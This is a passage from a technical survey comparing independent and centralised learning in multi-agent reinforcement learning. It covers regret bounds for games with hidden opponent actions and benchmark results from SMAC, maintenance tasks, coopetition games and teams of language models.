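The new algorithm keeps a list of candidate tables, each with a predicted total future reward and action probabilities for every state. At each state, A plays a mixture of the candidates' recommendations. Afterwards, A compares each candidate's prediction for a visited state with the reward received plus the same candidate's prediction for the next state, and reduces the weight of candidates that predicted too much. V-learning estimates the value of each state separately, so its estimates can contradict one another, whereas the new algorithm weights all the predictions in a table together. A sets the mixture separately at each state by planning against the worst transition probabilities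 B could cause, because A has never seen B's actions and cannot rule any of them out.

Against any opponent, the empirical Nash-value regret is on the order of $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ is now the total number of states across all steps. No algorithm can improve the dependence on $K$ or on A's number of actions, except by logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy (2025) had earlier proved a $\sqrt K$ bound against a weaker benchmark, the value of a game in which B sees A's action before choosing its own. In matching pennies, that value is −1 instead of 0.

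The drawback is that A must store and update the whole list, which has about $6\times10^{26}$ entries in a game with five steps, two states per step and 1,000 episodes. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach the same rate is an open problem.

### What A gains from seeing B

If A sees B's actions, it can achieve $\sqrt K$ Nash-value regret with a polynomial-time algorithm from Tian and colleagues. The algorithm is a single-player version of optimistic Nash Q-learning in which A plays its half of each stage game's solution. Its regret is on the order of $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$.

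| What A sees of B | Benchmark | Regret, up to constants and logarithms | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Best fixed policy | At least $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ | |
| Nothing | Nash value | $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Nothing | Empirical Nash value | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ | Unknown |
| Actions | Nash value | $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$ | Yes |
| Actions | Best fixed Markov policy | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$ | |
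| Actions and policies | Best fixed Markov policy | $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$ | No, under a standard assumption |
| Actions and policies | Best policy of any kind | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}$ | |

For the Nash value, algorithms that see the opponent's actions currently have a better rate than those that don't, among algorithms that a computer can run. With one opponent, 100 states per step, ten steps and five actions per player, however, the $K^{2/3}$ bound for learning without seeing the actions stays below the bound for the joint table until about 62 million episodes. With nine opponents, who have nearly two million joint actions, it stays below for more than $10^{24}$ episodes. These are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, so the figures are only a rough guide, but a joint table over many opponents is clearly a poor choice here.

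The November paper's introduction contrasts hidden actions with informed games, where it wrongly says that "sublinear external-regret guarantees have been well established". This is true of Nash-value regret, but for external regret it conflicts with the 2022 lower bound, which covers an opponent that commits to a Markov policy in every episode, as the November paper assumes. For informed games, the paper cites Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues (2017) and Qiaomin Xie and colleagues (2020). Liu, Wang and Jin describe the first as competing only with the Nash value, and Tian and colleagues report the same of the second.

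The lower bound doesn't apply if B keeps one Markov policy, and it rules out only regret bounds that are both sublinear in $K$ and polynomial in $H$. If an exponential factor is allowed, even a learner that observes nothing of B can achieve low external regret. It can treat each of its $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies as an option in a bandit problem, for a regret of about $H\sqrt{A^{SH}K}$. So in the worst case, a sublinear regret bound must include an exponential factor whether or not the learner observes B's actions.

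### Opponents with their own view of the game

All of this assumes that both players see the full state. That assumption fails in poker, where each player sees cards that the other does not. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) studies games in which each player sees only its own observations and actions. It assumes that the players' combined observations carry enough information to distinguish the hidden states. Under this assumption, a designer who controls all the players can learn an equilibrium from a polynomial number of episodes.

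In a partially observed two-player zero-sum game, a designer who controls only player A may need exponentially many episodes to match the Nash value. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove this even when player B follows one fixed deterministic policy that A knows, and A knows everything about the game except how likely each observation is in each state. When the state is fully observed, A can match the Nash value without exponentially many episodes, even if B's actions are hidden. The theorem hides both B's observations and its actions from A, so it doesn't show how much each adds to the number of episodes needed.

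Replays make low Nash-value regret possible. If A can look at B's observations and actions after each episode, as players of StarCraft and Dota can, its Nash-value regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K$ with polynomial factors, whatever B does. Replays don't make low external regret possible, because the hard games of Liu, Wang and Jin remain hard even when A sees every state and action. The algorithm that achieves the $\sqrt K$ rate is also impractical, since it searches over all the models of the game that fit the data.

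### Seeing the actions but not the payoffs

Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, turn the usual restriction round. Their learner sees the state and what the opponent does, but never learns a single payoff, its own included. It doesn't know the transition probabilities either, while the opponent may know everything. One structural fact makes up for all this. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so in every state, swapping the two players' actions swaps winner and loser:

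$$u(s,a,b)=-u(s,b,a)$$

The value of such a game is 0. If A plays $a$ against $b$ as often as it plays $b$ against $a$, the payoffs cancel, whatever they are. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz used this in 2010 for one-state games, in what they called a copycat strategy. Ablin and Cohen's version keeps a table of imaginary payoffs for each state, all starting at 0. Whenever A plays $a$ and B plays a different action $b$, A lowers its imaginary payoff for $(a,b)$ and raises the one for $(b,a)$ by the same amount. A then plays the safest policy for the imaginary game. For example, after one round in which A played X and B played Y, the imaginary payoff for X against Y is negative, so A stops playing X until the imaginary payoffs change.

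Over $T$ episodes, A's total payoff stays within the order of $n\sqrt{TSH}$ of zero, where $n$ is the number of actions and $S$ the total number of states. No learner can do better in the worst case, and the computation takes polynomial time. The bound applies in both directions, so A neither loses nor wins by much, even against a weak opponent.

Symmetry could also mean that swapping the players' whole policies reverses the expected total, even if single states favour one side. Ablin and Cohen found this class of games narrower than the one defined by symmetric payoffs in each state, though they had expected it to be more general. Every such game has an equivalent version with the same expected totals and symmetric payoffs in each state, obtained by moving some of the payoff from later steps to earlier ones, so the same algorithm works without modification. If the reversal must also hold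 for history-dependent policies, the class shrinks further, to games in which nothing the players do after their first differing actions affects the expected result.

The method carries over to symmetric games that are not zero-sum, where it keeps the two players' average payoffs equal, but both payoffs can be low. In the radio game, suppose B always uses high power. The first time A uses low power against it, A marks low against high as a loss and switches permanently to high power. Both transmitters then receive 0 in every slot. An independent learner, which sees its own rewards but nothing of B, would find that low power earns 1.

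## Deep-learning comparisons of the two approaches

Most of the guarantees so far are for games small enough that a table can hold a value for every state. Deep-learning researchers replace those tables with neural networks, give up the guarantees and compare methods by experiment. One designer usually controls all the agents, so the experiments test whether pooling information during training produces better agents than training each one only on what it observes.

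### StarCraft battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was the standard test for years. Each unit in a small army is a separate agent with a limited view. The units share one reward and fight an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. Much of the research on SMAC focused on methods such as QMIX that learn a value for the whole team. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) instead ran independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 SMAC maps in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* Each agent's critic received only that agent's recent observations, although all the agents shared network weights.

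The table gives median win rates in per cent after 10 million steps. MAPPO uses a critic with global information, and its figures come from another group's early report on the method.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 60 | 9 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 90 | 80 |
| 3 Marines against 3 Marines | 100 | 99.9 |
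| 2 Marines against 1 Zealot | 100 | 100 |

IPPO also beat QMIX on the first three maps, which are among the harder ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then replaced the local critics in their own code with critics that saw the full state, and results became substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

They credit much of IPPO's success to clipping, the feature that distinguishes PPO from simpler policy gradient methods. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability when the agent collected the data, and let $A$ be the credit for that action. PPO maximises

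$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon=0.2$ here. If an agent chose a successful action half the time, the objective gives it no reason to raise that probability above 60 per cent before it collects new data. When every agent changes its policy this cautiously, each agent's induced decision problem should also change more slowly. Without clipping, the same method did poorly on all six maps that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used for the test, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. So small steps are not the whole explanation, and they leave open what else clipping does. It does not keep the team as a whole close to its old behaviour, either. If ten agents each raise an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, that joint action becomes about six times as likely.

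Yu and colleagues published their fuller study of MAPPO in 2021 and found that PPO with either kind of critic could compete with the leading joint-value methods on SMAC. The zero on Corridor therefore probably reflects an early version of MAPPO and is weak evidence about centralised critics in general.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspected that SMAC lacks the traps of games like the climbing game because its battles last many steps. An agent can see its teammates advance and follow a moment later, so the team rarely has to commit to a risky move all at once. IPPO still failed in a one-shot game with such a trap. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that a policy given only the time step could win a fair share of games on many SMAC maps. Their revised benchmark, SMACv2, varies unit types and starting positions so that agents have to react to what they see. A high win rate on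 the original maps is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned to coordinate.

### Beyond StarCraft

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared independent learning, policy gradients with centralised critics, and value decomposition on a wide range of cooperative tasks. They released their code, EPyMARL, and two new environments in which agents must coordinate to earn rare rewards. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) builds on EPyMARL and adds fully cooperative tasks, including some where agents see images. Many methods considered state of the art on SMAC and simulated football did worse on these tasks than standard baselines.

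Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested independent and centralised methods on four games, with five random seeds and no tuning:

- **Simple Reference**, in which each of two agents knows only the other's target and has to communicate it. The independent learners ended with lower scores, except for a deep Q-learner with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations. It matched the centralised methods.
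- **Cooperative Space Invaders.** MAPPO did best, but plain deep Q-learning was also strong. Each player can do well by shooting as many aliens as it can, without regard to its partner.
- **Pong.** Only two methods won more than half their games. A method that models the opponent came first, with independent deep Q-learning close behind.
- **Predator and prey**, with three predators chasing one faster prey. The independent agents learned to perform well individually but failed to cooperate with allies or compete with enemies.

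Methods with similar total scores can differ in how well their agents coordinate. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, built a task in which agents choose jobs spread over a map. If two agents pick the same job, the nearer one keeps it and the other idles for a step. In 121 of 276 comparisons between pairs of methods, the average returns were within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as much time to such clashes as the other's.

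They then penalised agents for losing a conflict, in a version with five agents and 12 jobs. With the penalty, the conflict rate was 0.23 for independent Q-learning and 0.12 for QMIX. Reducing conflicts made little difference to return in this task: adding the penalty cut QMIX's conflict rate by 12 per cent but changed its return by less than 0.4 per cent.

In a foraging game where some food needs two agents to lift it, independent Q-learning coordinated better than MAPPO when there were two agents with full observability. Their returns were similar (0.994 and 0.984), but the Q-learners had 65 per cent fewer failed lifts. With three agents that saw only part of the field, MAPPO did better than IPPO. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, IPPO did much better, with 2.7 deliveries per episode to MAPPO's 0.12. MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, but they also delivered almost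 nothing. The warehouse is also partially observable, so partial observability alone does not predict that a centralised critic will help.

### The cost of acting separately

All these studies rank methods against each other, so none can say how far the best one falls short of what was possible. Bhustali and colleagues could measure this because their maintenance study has a near-optimal central planner to compare with. (Studies with up to 100 components have had to compare learners with rules of thumb.)

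Each agent looks after one component, which is undamaged, damaged or failed and deteriorates at random. Inspections are imperfect. Sending out a crew has a fixed cost, so agents also gain from doing their work at the same time. The number of working components the system needs ranges from one to all four.

Bhustali and colleagues trained each method ten times. The table shows the percentage by which each method's best run cost more than the planner's policy.

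| Method | Information and control | Four needed | Three needed | Two needed | One needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Q-learning | One controller picks the joint action | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| DCMAC | Agents see everything but act separately | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| IACC | Centralised critic, local policies | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| IAC | Local critics and policies | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
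| MAPPO | Centralised critic, local policies | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| IPPO | Local critics and policies | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| QMIX | Team value, local policies | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| VDN | Team value, local policies | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |

(The planner's policy is only nearly optimal and the costs are simulation averages, which is how VDN can come out slightly ahead.)

When the system needs only one component, the average loss is 10.3 per cent. This average includes DCMAC, whose agents see all the information while they act, and rises to 10.9 per cent without it. Every method still did far better than the best rule of thumb, which cost 39 per cent more than the planner.

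DCMAC's result separates two possible causes of the loss, missing information and independent choice of actions. Its agents have full information, but each chooses its action independently of the others' choices in that step, and this alone was associated with a loss of 6.8 per cent. The planner maintained two components and let the other two fail, while DCMAC's best policy maintained only one. IACC's best policy did maintain two, without any communication. The two agents each made a repair every five steps, with their schedules three steps apart, because each could time its repairs from its estimate of its own component's condition.

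The same pattern appeared when Bhustali and colleagues had the methods play the climbing game 25 times in a row, for a maximum total of 275. The joint controllers always reached 275. DCMAC always settled on the outcome worth 7, for a total of 175, and IACC usually did the same. VDN reached at most 150.

### Agents with their own interests

The agents in the maintenance study all share one goal, but those in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) gain from cooperating while also competing over the proceeds. The paper compares seven independent and nine centralised training methods on 20 simulated business relationships, in which each agent repeatedly chooses how much to contribute. The designer can reward each agent with its own payoff only, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, or the group's average payoff.

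The next table uses the middle option and compares the best independent method with the best centralised one in each class of game. A positive gap means the independent method scored higher.

| Class of game | Best centralised | Best independent | Gap, per cent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | ISAC | −4.8 (−6.7 to −2.8) |
| Trust | COMA | ISAC | +7.7 (+2.8 to +13.1) |
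| Collective action | MASAC | ISAC | +11.8 (+6.6 to +19.4) |
| Reciprocity | COMA | ISAC | −2.9 (−6.8 to +1.5) |

ISAC trains each agent separately with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards agents for keeping their behaviour varied. MASAC uses the same method with a centralised critic. Pant and Yu suggest that centralised critics struggle where agents' own actions change trust or loyalty, because the value the critic is trying to learn keeps changing. They did not test this explanation directly.

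The largest gap, 11.8 per cent, needs the most caution because it mostly reflects one game. That game, modelled on the Apache web server project, supplies 87 per cent of ISAC's total return across the five collective-action games. Pant and Yu report that independent learning led in four of the five. In the Apache game, MADDPG and two related centralised methods broke down numerically in every run under this reward, which removed them from the comparison.

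Which approach did better often depended on the reward. In a game modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent method earned 8.1 per cent more than the best centralised one when agents received only their own payoffs. The centralised method led by 1.7 per cent when rewards included a share of the partners' payoffs, and by 3.5 per cent when agents received the group average. The lead changed between the first two reward schemes in 11 of the 20 games, and in nine of those it passed from an independent method to a centralised one. This fits the theory, in which common rewards suit centralised learning best, but the differences are small compared with the variation between games and runs.

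### Teams of language models

Since 2025, researchers have faced the same choice when they train several language models to work together, for example as a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The agents' actions are mostly messages, which the agents receiving them can see. The approaches differ in whether the models learn together from a shared result.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes three ways to train the agents. The least demanding and most common trains only the model that assigns the work and freezes the others, so no agent's learning problem changes because another agent is learning. The second trains all the models together without a critic, usually by generating a group of attempts at a task and crediting each attempt by how far its reward is above the group's average. This can be unstable unless the designer rescales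 each agent's credit separately. If a planner's credits vary ten times as much as a coder's, a common scale would leave the coder with very small updates. The third trains each agent's policy against a centralised critic and takes the most engineering.

A critic's job is harder with language models than in StarCraft. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that the critic has to infer the state of the task, and what each agent knows, from long histories of text.

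*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues (2025) found that models trained together collaborate better than models trained separately. Its own method trains all agents on one collective signal, without estimating each agent's contribution, and the agents learn their roles instead of having them assigned. In support, it cites the success of IPPO with shared weights and a team reward on SMAC, but doubts about what SMAC measures weaken that precedent.

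In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) trained a team with a centralised critic and a joint reward for quality, speed and little wasted conversation. On 150 writing tasks, the team scored 98.7 per cent for structure and style. With only local rewards, the average number of turns rose from 8.3 to 12.1 and the score fell to 94.0 per cent, no better than the 94.2 per cent scored by two conversing agents built with the AutoGen framework. The experiment did not include a team whose members had trained separately, so it measures the value of a shared reward, not of joint training.

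*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes Optimas, a method that avoids joint training by improving one component at a time, using local rewards designed to agree with the overall goal. The survey recommends Optimas where joint training is too brittle or expensive. It also describes MHGPO, a three-stage search system that trains all three roles jointly. A single model plays every role, so the roles share weights, and the model learns from the reward for the final answer.

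Much of this literature compares a team with a single model. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), for instance, analyses one model writing a whole answer against specialised agents that each write a segment. These comparisons do not show whether the agents in a team should train together.

### What else differs between the two sides

The successful independent learners on SMAC shared network weights, so they were not independent in the sense of the theory. When ten agents share one network, every update draws on the experience of all ten, and no agent's policy can drift far from the others'. Lee and colleagues shared weights wherever agents had the same observations and actions, and they expect that without sharing, independent learners in Pong would have fallen further behind the method that models its opponent. Gross and colleagues note that a shared network needs less data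 to learn but specialises less in each agent's role.

**Tuning and training time.** Schroeder de Witt and colleagues adjusted IPPO's settings slightly for each map, Lee and colleagues used defaults throughout, and Pant and Yu froze all settings across games. In the maintenance study, Bhustali and colleagues tuned every method on the system that needs three components, then gave MAPPO and IPPO 20 million training steps and the other methods 2.5 million. The larger budget is reasonable because PPO has to collect new data for each update, but it makes IPPO's lead over IAC weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. The fair comparisons are MAPPO with IPPO and IACC with IAC, where the first method in each pair has a centralised critic. When the system needed one component, MAPPO saved 1.2 percentage points over IPPO, and IACC saved 8.6 over IAC. When it needed two, IACC saved 0.2 points over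 IAC, and MAPPO did 1.5 points worse than IPPO.

Bhustali and colleagues reported only the best run because they aimed to show what a method can reach. But MAPPO's results varied more between runs than IPPO's when the system needed one component, so someone who can train only once might prefer IPPO in that case.

Lee and colleagues attribute MAPPO's lead in Space Invaders to its critic's access to the joint action. However, MAPPO's critic normally does not take actions as input, and Pant and Yu describe their centralised critics as having access to the joint observation. Most deep-learning comparisons of centralised and independent learners therefore test the value of pooling observations rather than of seeing other agents' actions.

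Corrado and Hanna's central sampler comes closer to testing the role of actions, because it changes only which joint actions the training data contain. In nearly all of the games, agents were no more likely to find the best outcome when a different sampler balanced each agent's actions separately, ignoring their combinations.

When every agent sees the whole state, a centralised critic that adds only observations provides no extra information. When agents see less, memory can replace some of the missing information, as it did for the recurrent Q-learner in Simple Reference. Lee and colleagues gave QMIX and COMA recurrent networks in Space Invaders, where recurrent versions of MAPPO and deep Q-learning did worse than non-recurrent ones. Non-recurrent Q-learning may therefore have beaten QMIX in that game because of its network, not because its agents learned independently.

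### Which tasks reward joint information

Redundancy was the clearest predictor in the maintenance study, and a small calculation based on the proof of Bhustali and colleagues shows why. Take the two failed pumps from the section on centralised training, with a repair cost of 1 and a loss of 10 if the system is down. In the table there, one working pump was enough. If the system needs both pumps, the payoffs become:

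| | B repairs | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A repairs** | −2 | −11 |
| **A waits** | −11 | −10 |

When the system needs both pumps, A averages −6.5 from repairing and −10.5 from waiting against a partner that chooses at random. When one pump is enough, the averages are −1.5 and −5.5. Repairing is better by 4 in both systems, so a learner that averages over its partner's choices repairs every time. Both agents repairing is the best joint outcome only when the system needs both pumps.

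The value of joint information therefore depends on whether the action that does best on average against typical partners is also part of the best joint action. If it is, joint information can speed up learning but should not change which joint action the agents settle on. If it is not, as with spare pumps or in the climbing game, separate learners have an incentive to choose the wrong action, and a centralised critic may not correct them because it leaves each agent's average incentive unchanged. The gains then tend to come from a controller that picks the joint action, as joint Q-learning did.

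The effect is weaker when agents can watch a partner commit and then respond, because they do not need to guess. This may be why independent learners did well on SMAC. Joint information also helps little in tasks that one agent can do alone, such as Space Invaders or capturing prey in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*.

Pooled training can also help when one agent holds a fact that its partner needs, as in Simple Reference. It can teach the agents to signal that fact, but only if they have a way to signal when they act. A designer can check much of this before training anything large by listing the moments when one agent's best action depends on another agent's choice that it cannot see or wait for.
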